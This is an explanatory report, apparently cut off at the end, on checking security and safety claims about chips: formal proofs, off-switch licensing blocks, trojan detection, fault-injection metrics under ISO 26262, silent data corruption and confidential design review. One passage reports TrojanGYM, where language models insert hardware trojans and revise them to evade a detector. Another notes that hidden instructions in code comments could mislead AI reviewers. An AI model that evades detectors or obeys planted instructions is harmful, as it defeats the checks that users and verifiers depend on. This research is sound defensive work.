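Ordinary processors fail this strict test for legitimate reasons. For example, some multipliers finish early when one of the numbers is zero. Engineers therefore agree on a list of things that may affect timing, such as memory addresses and the direction a program takes at a branch, and programmers make sure that secret data doesn't influence them. The remaining task is to prove that nothing else affects timing.

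*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) proves that the data in a processor core can affect the core's timing only through an agreed list of events. The core runs part of the open RISC-V instruction set, processes instructions in four stages, predicts branches and handles interrupts. The proof compares it with a "shadow" core that contains dummy data and receives only the events on the list. The two cores always keep the same timing, so the real data cannot affect it in any other way. The Rocq proof assistant checked every step.

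The proof failed at first because the list omitted a register. When an interrupt arrives, the core jumps to the address in that register, so if a program has stored a secret there, the jump reveals something about the secret. An earlier project that verified software for RISC-V had also missed this. Lau and colleagues added the register to the list, completed the proof and combined it with an automatic check of a compiled encryption program. The result covers hardware and software together, but only for timing measured in whole clock cycles. It excludes power consumption and physical attacks, and it relies on unproved assumptions about how the memory behaves. It also applies to a core that runs one thread at a time, whereas a GPU runs thousands.

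Power consumption needs a different kind of check, because it varies with the values on a chip's wires. A common defence is masking, which splits each secret into random shares so that no single wire reveals anything about it. The largest design in this group of studies is Adams Bridge, an open-source circuit for quantum-resistant cryptography that is part of Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) reports that Adams Bridge has 30 modules and about 1.17 million gate-equivalent cells. In one of its main operations, Adams Bridge masks only the first layer of the calculation, then recombines the shares and relies on shuffling the order of the remaining steps.

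An automated tool that traces which wires depend on which secrets flagged 165 wires in Adams Bridge as possible leaks. *Machine-Checked Cardinality Bounds for Masked Barrett Reduction* (2026) then proved that each of these wires leaks at most one bit per observation, but an attacker can observe a chip many times. The limit on leakage across several stages also requires fresh randomness between them, which Adams Bridge lacks. The tool's findings fit other evidence. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) reports that one outside team had analysed the power consumption of the first release and that another researcher had found gaps in its masking by reading the RTL.

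*Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026) reports that the vendor regards some of the weak places as intentional trade-offs. This could be a fair defence, depending on what the vendor claimed. The findings contradict a claim that power measurements reveal nothing about the keys. They may be compatible with a claim that an attack would cost more than it was worth, but then the vendor has to state that cost.

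### Why small blocks and not whole chips?

Each stored bit doubles the number of states a design can be in. A design with 266 stored bits has about as many possible states as there are atoms in the observable universe. One megabyte of on-chip memory holds 8.4 million bits, so the number of possible states is about 2.5 million digits long.

Solvers can reason about many states at once, so they can sometimes handle a large design. A property that depends on only a few dozen bits can be easy to prove even on a big chip, because the tool can ignore the rest of the design. But a claim such as "no program exceeds the export limit at any setting" depends on almost everything in the chip, and no current solver could prove it for an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors.

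Engineers therefore isolate a block of the design and let the solver put any values on its input wires. If the proof succeeds, the property holds whatever the rest of the chip does, even if it is malicious. This makes small security blocks attractive to a verifier who distrusts the claimant. If the proof needs an assumption about a neighbouring block, someone has to prove that assumption too.

Lau and colleagues proved that the multiplier meets its own specification, then proved that the core works with any multiplier that meets that specification. So a designer who changes the multiplier has to redo only the multiplier's proof.

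Checking a design in pieces can also miss faults that arise between them. In *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018), researchers inserted bugs modelled on real ones into two open RISC-V processor designs. Some kinds of bug escaped leading formal tools, simulation and manual review, and the researchers said one of the difficulties was that parts of a design are treated as black boxes. Tools have improved since 2018, but this is still common because large designs are hard to handle without it.

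### What would an off-switch have to prove?

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes limiting an AI chip's usage with thousands of very small blocks scattered across it. Each block would control a minor but essential part of the chip, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer returns a signed licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before raising its usage allowance. Because each licence is tied to one random number, the owner cannot use it twice.

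Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100. To use the chip without a licence, the owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

The allowance works much like the licence counter, and a verifier could prove its rules in the same way. A single proof would cover all identical copies of a block. The signature check would be harder to prove correct because it relies on multiplying very large numbers, which solvers handle badly. People would probably need to guide that proof, as they did for the RISC-V core.

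Petrie gives four rules for the allowance. The table restates each rule as a property of the block and lists something that a proof about the block alone would not settle.

| Rule | Property of the block | Still to be shown about the rest of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| The allowance starts at zero. | After a reset, the stored allowance is 0. | The reset signal reaches the block every time the power comes on. |
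| A valid licence raises it. | The allowance rises only when the block accepts a licence for its current random number. | The random numbers are unpredictable and do not repeat. |
| Each operation lowers it by one. | Every operation that passes through the block subtracts 1. | Useful work cannot take a route that avoids the blocks. |
| At zero, the block stops its piece of the chip. | When the allowance is 0, the block's output carries no result. | The chip cannot do useful work without that output. |

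The random numbers come from a circuit that exploits tiny electrical variations. The RTL does not describe these variations, so no proof about the RTL can show that the numbers are random. Petrie acknowledges the difficulty and suggests adding some blocks that instead count licences in permanent memory.

Routes that avoid the blocks are probably the bigger problem. In what Petrie calls "execution bypass", the owner rewrites a program to use only parts of the chip that no block controls. The proposed remedy is to audit the layout and confirm that several blocks control every path for calculations and data. Tools can trace wires through very large designs, because tracing doesn't require checking every possible state. But a list of wires doesn't show what a programmer could do with them. If the blocks control only the tensor cores, for example, the owner could still run an AI model more slowly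 on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, and the claim would have to state how much more slowly.

The circuits that carry random numbers out and licences in need little proof. Each block checks the signature itself, so even if these circuits are faulty or malicious, the most they can do is withhold licences and stop the chip from working. The buyer will mind this even if the issuer doesn't, because it would be another kill switch.

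Whether a block's behaviour is a security flaw can depend on the rest of the design. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined the block that receives configuration commands in NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. In simulation, the block accepted all 31 test commands without checking whether the sender had permission, and 30 reached their intended circuits (the other had an unused address). Examining the block alone can't show whether this matters, because it would be a serious flaw if untrusted software could reach the block but harmless if another circuit checked permissions first.

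### Hidden functions that no property names

Each proof described so far protects something the engineer has named, such as a counter or a key. The timer in the H20 dispute would cut the power without touching either. A verifier could write a property about the power controls, but a hidden function might instead slow the memory or corrupt one result in a million, and nobody can list every possibility.

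*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents a way round this for circuits in which the result for one input does not depend on any earlier or later input. An encryption circuit is an example, because the same text and key should give the same output whatever the circuit encrypted before.

The method compares two copies of the circuit that receive the same inputs. The solver chooses a separate starting state for each copy, which represents any possible history. If the circuit contains a hidden timer, the solver can make it go off in one copy but not the other, then look for any difference in their outputs or stored values. The verifier doesn't need a specification, a trusted copy of the design, or knowledge of what the trojan does or what triggers it.

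Duque Antón and colleagues tried this on 28 public benchmark circuits for AES and RSA encryption, each with a planted trojan. Some of the trojans waited for a certain number of clock cycles or encryptions. The method detected all 28, and each property took one to three seconds to check on a desktop computer. The comparison missed one trojan, designed to drain a battery, because it affected no signal that depends on the circuit's inputs. A final step, which lists every signal the comparison has not covered, detected it. Versions without trojans passed, after the researchers resolved two false alarms in the RSA circuits.

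The method would not find the secret refill in the licence counter. A licence counter is supposed to depend on its history, so two copies with different histories will differ even without a secret refill. The refill also responds only to the current input, and both copies would receive SECRET in the same tick, so they would react in the same way. The researchers excluded three benchmarks whose triggers also depend only on the current input. In an arithmetic circuit, a verifier can cover this case by also proving that every answer is mathematically correct.

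The matrix units on an AI chip seem to be good candidates for this method, since each result should depend only on its inputs. But the behaviour of the circuits that schedule work and manage memory and power routinely depends on what happened earlier, and unfortunately a kill switch would fit most naturally among those circuits.

### AI tools that search for trojans

When no proof is available, someone has to review the RTL, and AI models now do some of this work. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a short description of what a root of trust must protect and which parties it should treat as untrusted. Some agents looked for security bugs, another tried to reject their findings, and another wrote tests to reproduce the findings that remained.

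The agents scanned 23,500 lines of RTL from OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, and reported five bugs. All five were reproducible in simulation, and OpenTitan's maintainers confirmed that they were previously unknown. The scan cost $146, which is little compared with the price of a new set of masks. The results don't show how many bugs the agents missed.

The researchers tested the system on 34 firmware bugs that Caliptra's developers had fixed after the AI models' training data ended. The system found 10 with one model and 17 with another. The first model had spotted 18, but the reviewing agents wrongly dismissed eight. Results also varied between runs. In five scans of another set of Caliptra firmware with the same model, 16 of the 25 issues turned up in only one scan, so a verifier should repeat the scan.

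All of these were honest mistakes by designers. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code contains nothing meant to manipulate the AI, such as instructions hidden in comments. A verifier who suspects the claimant cannot assume that. Removing the comments would help, but misleading signal names could still cause the AI to overlook the suspicious part.

Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *VeriChat*, combined an AI assistant with simulation and formal tools. They tested it on a small encryption circuit in which they had hidden a trojan that leaked the key when given a rare three-byte input. The assistant found seven storage elements that the circuit did not need, wrote a simulation that triggered the trojan, and then wrote a property that the solver showed to be false. Its first two sets of properties had failed for unhelpful reasons.

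The formal step is less impressive than it looks, because the assistant wrote the property after it had found the trigger. The solver also reported the violation at step 1, too early for a three-byte input to have arrived after a reset. The solver seems to have started from an arbitrary state, so the counterexample alone does not show that the trojan can go off in practice, although the simulation does. Saha and colleagues also report a score of 87.73 percent, which is the share of correct statements in the assistant's answers to 40 questions about hardware security, not a detection rate. The study provides no detection rate, because they planted only one trojan.

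Other tools use a classifier, an AI model trained to sort designs into clean and infected ones. Classifiers can score very well on designs similar to their training examples. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) cites a detector that scored 99 percent on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed trojans and false alarms.

Detectors catch fewer trojans when the attacker can adapt. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models, which each inserted four types of trojan into each of four designs, making 64 cases. After each detection, the model received the detector's report and could try again, up to four attempts in total. By the end, 36 percent of the cases had evaded the detector. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, evaded it in 12.5 percent of its cases at the first attempt and in 68.75 percent by the fourth.

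The detector caught a working trojan in roughly a quarter of all cases, not in 64 percent as Sreekumar and colleagues conclude. In about 40 percent of all cases, the language model produced code that did not compile or failed its functional tests, so there was no working trojan to catch. About 60 percent of the working trojans therefore got through.

The detector had already been improved. The original caught none of 14 trojans from an earlier project, while the new version caught half, or 60 percent excluding the hardest type. A claimant with access to a verifier's detector could practise evading it in the same way, so the verifier should keep the detector private and treat a clean result as weak evidence. A positive result is more useful because the verifier can follow it up with a simulation or a proof.

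### Proving the wrong property

A chip may have no usage limit even if a correct proof shows that its licence counter never rises without a valid message. The counter might never fall, or the chip might ignore it and keep working at zero. The verifier needs to prove at least two more properties, that each unit of work lowers the counter and that no work starts when the counter is at zero. Even then, somebody has to define a unit of work. If the design counts a batch of any size as one unit, the owner can run the chip indefinitely on a small licence by making the batches enormous.

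*Security Properties for Open-Source Hardware Designs* (2024) notes that researchers have plenty of open designs and tools but few published properties to check. It provides 11 properties for a design with 66 known bugs and 20 for one with 99, and uses a commercial tool to confirm that the properties find known bugs. These properties were written by people who knew what they were looking for, which a verifier examining a new chip does not.

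Hasan and colleagues survey a growing number of AI tools that write properties from design documents and RTL. A verifier can safely accept a proof written by an AI model or by the claimant, because a program can check every step. But no program can check whether the property being proved captures what people meant. Wang points out that an AI assistant may misunderstand an ambiguous requirement, build the wrong circuit and then write tests that confirm the misunderstanding. An AI tool can misunderstand a requirement in the same way when it writes properties, so the party that relies on the claim should approve them, and nobody should be able to change them without that party's knowledge when a proof fails.

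The verifier can look for gaps in a list of properties, as in a set of tests, by planting faults in a copy of the design. If the verifier deletes the line that lowers the licence counter and every proof still succeeds, the list is missing a property.

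## How are claims about safe failure checked?

A chip that helps steer a car will eventually suffer a fault, however good its design. Functional safety is the chip's ability to correct such faults or raise an alarm in time. Engineers check it mainly with fault injection, in which they cause errors on purpose and count how many the chip detects.

### From safe failure to a percentage

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers two kinds of failure. Systematic failures come from mistakes, such as an error in the RTL, and companies are supposed to prevent them by working carefully. Random hardware failures occur in individual chips at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate how often they happen.

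Carmakers set safety goals, for example that the car must never brake hard without a reason, and give each goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers write a failure rate as λ and measure it in FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation.

A *single-point fault* occurs in a circuit that has no safety mechanism, and leads directly to a breach of a safety goal. A *residual fault* has the same effect in a circuit that does have a mechanism, because the mechanism misses it. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the total failure rate that remains after subtracting both:

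SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ

As *ACCESS* (2024) explains, both sums cover only the safety-related hardware. Suppose this hardware has a total fault rate of 400 FIT, of which single-point faults account for 1 FIT and residual faults for 2 FIT. The SPFM is then 1 − 3/400, or 99.25 percent.

Because the SPFM is a ratio, a chip can score well and still fail too often. A larger chip with 2,000 FIT and the same SPFM of 99.25 percent would have 15 FIT of dangerous faults. The standard therefore also limits the rate of dangerous faults, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the limit for ASIL D as 10 FIT. A separate metric covers latent faults, such as a broken alarm circuit, which do no harm until another fault occurs. *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5* lists the targets for that metric.

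| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Rate of dangerous random failures | 100 FIT | 100 FIT | 10 FIT |

The current edition of the standard's hardware part (International Organization for Standardization (ISO), 2018) allows a company to examine each possible cause of failure separately instead of calculating the overall rate. It excludes from the metrics any mechanism that reacts too slowly to prevent harm. ISO (2026) opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the next edition on 14 October, so the targets could change.

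### Running a fault-injection campaign

To fill in the formula, engineers need to know what share of faults the safety mechanisms miss. They usually find out by simulating the netlist, which contains the individual gates where faults occur.

Checking starts with a list of the possible faults. For permanent damage, the usual model is a wire stuck at 0 or at 1, so each wire gives two faults. A temporary fault flips one signal at one clock tick, so every pairing of a signal with a tick is a separate fault. No one can try every pair, so Efody recommends in *Whose fault is it?* picking pairs at random from the tests that engineers already run on the design.

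Engineers next run a program on the design without any fault and record the results, which is called a golden run. In *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, Nabil, Saied and colleagues (2025) at Siemens describe the loop that follows. For each fault on the list, the software resets the design, injects the fault, runs the program again, removes the fault and compares the results with the golden run. The Siemens team did this on NVDLA, Nvidia's published AI accelerator design. They ran the accelerator on an emulator and the rest of the system as ordinary software, which was about 1,000 times faster than simulating everything.

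Engineers then classify the outcomes. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a study of an AI accelerator for satellites, used four classes for its 100,000 injections per scenario: no effect, detected and corrected, a hang, and an incorrect result. An incorrect result without an alarm is the dangerous outcome. A hang can be safe if another circuit detects it and restarts the chip.

Some faults are still spreading through the design when the test ends, so nobody knows whether they would have caused harm. Efody advises counting doubtful cases as dangerous. A claimant who counts them as harmless will get a better score from the same simulations, so a verifier should ask how many doubtful cases there were.

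A campaign can also show which mechanisms work well together. Nabil and colleagues tested a small controller for a serial data link by holding each of 41 signals at 0 and then at 1, which gave 82 faults. A checksum on the data caught 48.7 percent of the faults, a time limit on each transfer caught 44.0 percent, and reading the data back and comparing it caught 65.0 percent. Reading back together with the time limit caught 96.3 percent, because reading back detects corrupted data and the time limit detects transfers that never finish.

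### How precise is the result?

Suppose engineers draw 10,000 faults at random from those that would produce a wrong output if nothing caught them. The safety mechanism detects 9,920, so its estimated coverage *c* is 99.2 percent. A different random draw would give a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much:

standard error = √(*c*(1 − *c*) / *n*) = √(0.992 × 0.008 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0009

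The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is 1.96 times the standard error, or a little under 0.2 percentage points. The true coverage probably lies between 99.0 and 99.4 percent, and the low end of that range is only just above a target of 99 percent.

If the mechanism had detected 9,910 faults, the range would have been 98.9 to 99.3 percent, which would not have shown whether it met the target. Efody suggests enlarging the sample in such cases. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would require simulating about 34,000 faults. A company can avoid much of this simulation by designing its chip to beat the target comfortably.

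Surprisingly, the size of the chip hardly matters. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, give the usual formula for the sample size *n*:

*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*²(*N* − 1) / (*t*²*p*(1 − *p*)))

Here *N* is the number of possible faults, *e* is the margin of error, *t* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, and *p* is the expected share of faults that lead to failure. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points and a *p* of 0.8 percent, a design with a million possible faults needs a sample of about 7,560, and one with a billion needs about 7,620. Engineers who cannot guess *p* can use the most cautious value, 50 percent, but then they need a sample of about 240,000.

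Ruospo and colleagues checked such samples against tests of every possible fault in two small image-recognition networks. The faults corrupted the stored numbers that make up each network. Injecting about 1.5 percent of the possible faults was enough for precise results. But they warn against using a sample drawn from the whole network to judge its individual parts. In one network, such a sample included 27 faults in the first layer and more than 2,000 in each of several later layers.

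The same thing can happen on a chip. If the power controller contains 0.1 percent of the fault sites, only about ten of 10,000 sampled faults will fall in it. Even if the chip detects all ten, it could still miss up to 26 percent of the controller's faults, at 95 percent confidence. A verifier who cares about a particular block should ask for a separate sample from it.

### What the margin of error leaves out

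The margin of error accounts only for chance variation in which faults are sampled. Its calculation also treats every fault on the list as equally likely in real life, although some gates fail far more often than others. Efody recommends checking that a rare type of cell with a very high failure rate is adequately represented in the sample, and giving extra weight to memories without error correction.

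The result also depends on the program that runs during the test, because a fault in a circuit that the program never uses will appear harmless. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, removed such faults before injecting any, which cut the list for one typical program from 6,925 sites to 1,507. This made sense because they were studying what errors look like, but in a safety claim, whether these faults are counted can change the score. If 80 of 10,000 faults go undetected and the claimant adds another 10,000 that the program could not trigger, the miss rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 percent although the chip is no safer. Harmless faults belong in the SPFM, but a claimant should have to show that they are harmless in every use the chip is meant for.

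The failure rates are often estimates too. Nabil and colleagues note that engineers calculate a chip's basic failure rate from published equations, using inputs such as the number of transistors. The whole calculation also assumes that real faults behave like stuck wires or flipped bits, and evidence from data centres gives good reason to doubt this.

### What have assessors certified?

Carmakers can use independent assessments as well as the claimant's own figures. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has assessed several of Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars. Hicok's *NVIDIA Xavier Achieves Industry First with Expert Safety Assessment* reports that the Xavier chip received ASIL D for its development process but ASIL C for random hardware faults. For the later Orin chip, NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* reports ASIL D for systematic requirements and ASIL B for random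 faults.

The target is 99 percent at ASIL D but 90 percent at ASIL B, which allows ten times the share of dangerous faults, and the standard only recommends that designers work to the ASIL B target. A buyer who sees "ASIL D" in an advertisement could easily assume that the chip meets the higher one. This does not make Orin unsafe, because a carmaker can add a second, independent chip that checks the first. TÜV SÜD also judged that Nvidia's complete Orin board met ASIL D, although it was assessing the board's concept. In either case, the carmaker still has to show that the whole system reaches the grade.

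Assessors work largely from documents. Under ISO 26262, companies record the results of their safety activities in "work products", which include the safety analysis and the evidence behind it. A buyer can't tell from a grade alone whether the assessor chose the fault sample, reran some of the fault injections or only read the claimant's report. A verifier with access to the netlist could do all three, and rerunning a few hundred randomly chosen injections would take little work and could catch a false report.

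Certificates with similar names can cover different things. In January 2025 Nvidia announced that TÜV SÜD had certified its cybersecurity process, meaning the way its engineers work. TÜV SÜD had also found that version 6.0 of DriveOS, the operating system for these chips, conformed to ASIL D, though the certificate was still pending. Another German company, TÜV Rheinland, had assessed Nvidia's driving software against United Nations safety requirements. None of these results measures how many random faults a chip detects.

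Nvidia also runs an inspection laboratory. ANAB (2025), an American accreditation body, lists it as a "second party" inspector, meaning it has an interest in what it inspects. The listed method is to review documents against Nvidia's own safety requirements. Nvidia says the laboratory inspects the software and systems that partners build on its vehicle platform. These inspections are therefore not an outside check of Nvidia's chips.

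Small processors can reach the strictest grade, ASIL D, more easily because they are cheaper to duplicate. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) reports that a certification body gave ASIL D to a processor from Andes Technology in 2025. The processor has two cores in lockstep, meaning both run the same program while a circuit compares their results. Doing this for an entire AI chip would roughly double the hardware needed for each calculation.

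### Wrong answers in data centres

Companies that train AI models rarely pay for full duplication. Data-centre GPUs have error-correcting memory, but much of the logic that does the calculations has no such protection. A defect there can cause *silent data corruption*, in which the chip produces a wrong result without signalling an error.

Using Google's measurements, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 5,000 of every million chips in the company's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. These include defects that appear only after some time in use. About 1,000 of every million chips silently corrupt data. Across eleven hardware platforms from several suppliers, this rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer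 platforms were not clearly better. Mitra and colleagues regard these as minimum figures because more testing kept finding more bad chips.

Defective chips fail intermittently. Google put checks into thousands of AI training jobs, and the median defective AI accelerator gave 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. Errors are more frequent across a large training job, which uses thousands of chips. If 16 of a job's 16,000 chips are defective and each errs at this rate, the job will produce a wrong output about every three days.

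Reports from actual training jobs suggest a similar scale, though they include only the errors that somebody noticed. Tung and colleagues cite Google's report of silent corruption every week or two while training its Gemini models. They also cite Meta's report that silent corruption caused 1.4 percent of unexpected GPU interruptions while it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100s.

Buyers can check for faulty chips without seeing the design. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta does this with AMD's MI350X GPUs. Meta's software repeats training steps and compares checksums of the results. If the checksums differ, it runs the same calculation on every GPU in the machine and identifies the one whose result differs from all the others as faulty. Meta uses the check both before and after a machine joins the training pool, and it catches more than twice as much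 silent corruption as the supplier's own tool. This is good evidence that a verifier should not rely on the claimant's diagnostics alone.

### Why did the models miss these faults?

An ordinary simulation assumes that the chip was made exactly as designed. It can reveal a design mistake that affects every chip, but not the damage a speck of dirt did to one of them. To represent such damage, engineers have to add a fault model, and real defects often don't fit the model.

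Mitra and colleagues call the stuck-wire model "grossly inaccurate". Some defects appear only at a certain combination of voltage, temperature and clock speed, while the model assumes the wire is always stuck. Engineers use the same sorts of model to generate factory tests, which catch many bad chips, but often by accident. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for one class of defect, over 90 percent of detections cannot be explained by the intended test conditions.

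Factories also seldom test a chip for more than a few minutes, whereas the tests that find these defects in data centres can take hours. Simulation is usually too slow to trace an error that appears after billions of clock cycles. Other chips develop defects only after they leave the factory. Of the defective chips that Google sent back for detailed analysis, 29 percent failed tests they had previously passed, and the makers could not reproduce any fault in another 36 percent. Google chose which chips to send, so these shares may not apply to all defective chips.

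Tung and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, simulated stuck wires in what is probably the most detailed public study of faults in a data-centre GPU. The simulations took more than three million hours of simulator time, even though the model included only two of the GPU's many processing units. They produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and 28,000 in which the GPU hung or reported an error, so nearly half of the faults that had any effect were silent.

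Some common software checks perform badly because they look for infinities or for the special value that marks an invalid calculation, and these made up only 1 percent of the corrupted values in the study. About half were zeros, which are hard to distinguish from real results. Many tools for injecting faults in software flip a single bit, but fewer than 40 percent of the values with flipped bits had just one wrong bit.

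Tung and colleagues defend the stuck-wire model by arguing that commercial EDA tools generally cannot simulate more realistic models, and that most faults reach the output along the same paths and so produce similar errors. This is a reasonable argument about what corrupted data looks like, but it does not show how often defects occur or whether a given test will trigger them, and a safety claim depends on both.

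A coverage figure of 99.2 percent therefore refers only to the modelled faults. How much this matters depends on the safety mechanism. A lockstep comparison detects any disagreement between two cores, whatever caused it, so its coverage should remain fairly high for unmodelled defects. A routine that periodically tests for stuck wires may miss a defect that appears only when the chip is hot.

### Faults that are not random

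A chip can meet every ASIL D target and correctly run an AI model that fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO 26262 excludes such failures, which occur without a malfunction, and Andreasyan and colleagues explain that carmakers need another standard, ISO 21448, for errors of perception and planning. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery.

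The metrics don't cover deliberate attacks either, and carmakers use a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for those. In the worked example, the chip missed 80 of 10,000 faults. If faults strike at random, 0.8 percent go undetected, but an attacker who can cause faults at will would choose one of the 80 every time.

A hidden function has no failure rate. If a designer put the 500-hour timer from the H20 dispute into a processor with two lockstep cores, both cores would contain it and stop at the same time, so the circuit that compares them would detect no difference.

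## Can outsiders check a design without seeing it?

A proof about a chip normally requires its RTL, which is among a chip company's most valuable assets. A competitor could copy from it, and an attacker could search it for weaknesses. The claimant may not be allowed to show all of it, because some of the IP cores belong to other companies, whose licences can forbid disclosure.

The verifier also has secrets, because the properties it wants to check reveal what it suspects. If a government asks about a particular wire in the power controller, a dishonest claimant learns to put the next kill switch somewhere else.

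Companies that buy IP cores have the same problem, and most of the research is about them. *Poster* (Liu, Luo et al., 2024) describes how buyers review a core's RTL before they sign a contract, while vendors rely on non-disclosure agreements to prevent theft. These agreements take a lot of staff time and still leave some risk. They also depend on courts that both companies respect, so they would give a chip company little protection against a foreign government.

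### Reading the design in a secure room

A claimant can invite the verifier's engineers to study the design at its own premises, on computers with no network connection. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (Speith, Schweins and colleagues, 2021) reports that developers of hardware for the military and critical infrastructure already have to do all their design work on disconnected machines at the manufacturer's site.

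A secure room allows the most thorough checks. The engineers can run simulations and proofs, and when a tool flags a problem, they can look at the circuit to decide whether it is a false alarm. But they will remember some of what they read, and searching them when they leave can't prevent that.

A claimant that owns the computers used for the check could install a proof tool that always reports success, and could record which properties the verifier's engineers checked. The engineers should therefore bring their own computer and tools. They should leave the storage behind when they go. Even then, they can't tell whether the files in the room are the ones the factory received.

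The claimant could instead put the design on a server run by a third party and let the verifier work on it remotely. Speith and colleagues suggest this for IP cores. Both sides would have to trust whoever runs the server, and rival states may struggle to find anyone suitable.

### Encrypted design files

IEEE 1735 is an industry standard for sending someone a design that they can use but not read. The vendor encrypts the design with a random session key. It then encrypts the session key separately for each company whose EDA tools it wants to support, and puts everything into one file. Each tool contains a private key, which it uses to recover the session key and decrypt the design in memory. It then simulates the design or turns it into a netlist, and shows the user only what the vendor permits.

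A verifier could test a claimant's design in this form without any special arrangement, but the private key is stored in software on the verifier's own computer. Speith and colleagues looked for these keys in tools from six companies and found all 13. Finding them took about an hour per tool for Intel and Cadence, and Cadence's tool stored its keys unprotected. The best-defended tool, from Xilinx, took two weeks. Most encrypted designs carry a copy of the session key for each of several tools, so one leaked private key can open a file even if every other tool is secure.

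Someone with the keys can also change a design and encrypt it again. An earlier attack did not need the keys. CERT/CC, which publishes notices about software flaws, warned that an attacker could recover a whole design by feeding altered files to an EDA tool and observing its responses, and could insert a hardware trojan into the encrypted file.

All six companies acknowledged the findings of Speith and colleagues, and had improved their tools or were working on it. But better cryptography can't repair the standard, because a tool has to decrypt a design to work on it and the computer's owner can read the memory. Speith and colleagues considered running the whole tool in a protected area of the processor, but objected that this would be slow and that the buyer would still get a layout from which a skilled engineer could recover the design.

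The second objection applies to buyers, who need the design to make a chip. A verifier needs only the result of the check, so protected hardware may work better for verification than for selling designs, provided both sides trust the hardware's maker.

Speith and colleagues also doubt that all this secrecy is necessary. Most protected cores implement well-known interfaces or algorithms, which seldom give the vendor much of an advantage. A claimant could perhaps show a verifier those parts openly and argue only about the rest.

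### Computing on a secret design

With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that it knows a secret with a certain property, without revealing the secret. Mouris and Tsoutsos, in *Pythia*, use such proofs to test a netlist that the verifier never sees. The verifier chooses test inputs *x*. The claimant runs a publicly known simulator *P* on these inputs and its secret netlist *w*, and announces the output:

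*y* = *P*(*x*, *w*)

The claimant then proves that it holds a netlist for which the simulator gives *y*. The simulator also computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the netlist. If the digest is the same in every test, the claimant used the same netlist each time.

Pythia's protocol is meant to work even if the claimant tries to cheat, but it can prove only the results of tests. To find the secret refill in the licence counter, the verifier would still have to happen to try SECRET, and each attempt would take much longer than in ordinary simulation. Mouris and Tsoutsos used a machine with 96 virtual processor cores and 748 gigabytes of memory, and found it impractical to prove more than about 650 gates at once. They split larger circuits into parts, and the largest circuit they split had about 3,600 wires. *zk-Sherlock*, by Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos, applies zero-knowledge proofs to the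 search for trojans in hidden designs.

Another branch of cryptography lets two parties compute a result from secrets that each of them holds. In one common method, the first party represents the computation as a circuit and gives each wire two random labels, one meaning 0 and the other 1. It uses the labels to encrypt the four rows of each gate's truth table. The second party receives one label for each of the circuit's input wires. With the labels for a gate's two input wires, it can decrypt exactly one row of that gate's table, which contains a label for the output wire. It works through the circuit this way without knowing what any label means, then uses a decoding table to turn the last labels into the answer.

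The second party gets the labels for its own inputs by *oblivious transfer*, a protocol that lets a receiver choose one of several messages without the sender learning which.

In *Garbled EDA*, Hashemi, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied this method to electronic design automation (EDA) tools, so that the owner of an IP core, the chip designer and the tool company could each keep their secrets. In their working prototype, however, the core's owner has to trust the tool company with the raw design. They tested it only on simulation.

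Luo, Judson and colleagues (2022) went beyond simulation with *ppSAT*, which lets two parties check whether their logical formulas can both be true at once, without either seeing the other's. In formal verification, one formula would describe the design and the other a violation.

| Arrangement | What the verifier learns | What the claimant learns | What the verifier must trust | What the claimant must trust |
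|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room | As much of the design as its engineers can remember | The properties, if it can monitor the computers | That the files are the real design | The engineers |
| IEEE 1735 file | Test results, or the whole design if it extracts a key | Nothing | The tool company, and that nobody altered the file | The tool company and the verifier |
| Zero-knowledge proof of test results | The outputs for its tests | The tests | The cryptography, and that the netlist is the real design | The cryptography |
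| Joint solving | Whether the property holds | Whether the property holds | That the claimant's formula describes the real design | The cryptography, and that the verifier follows the protocol |

### How BlindMarket checks a property

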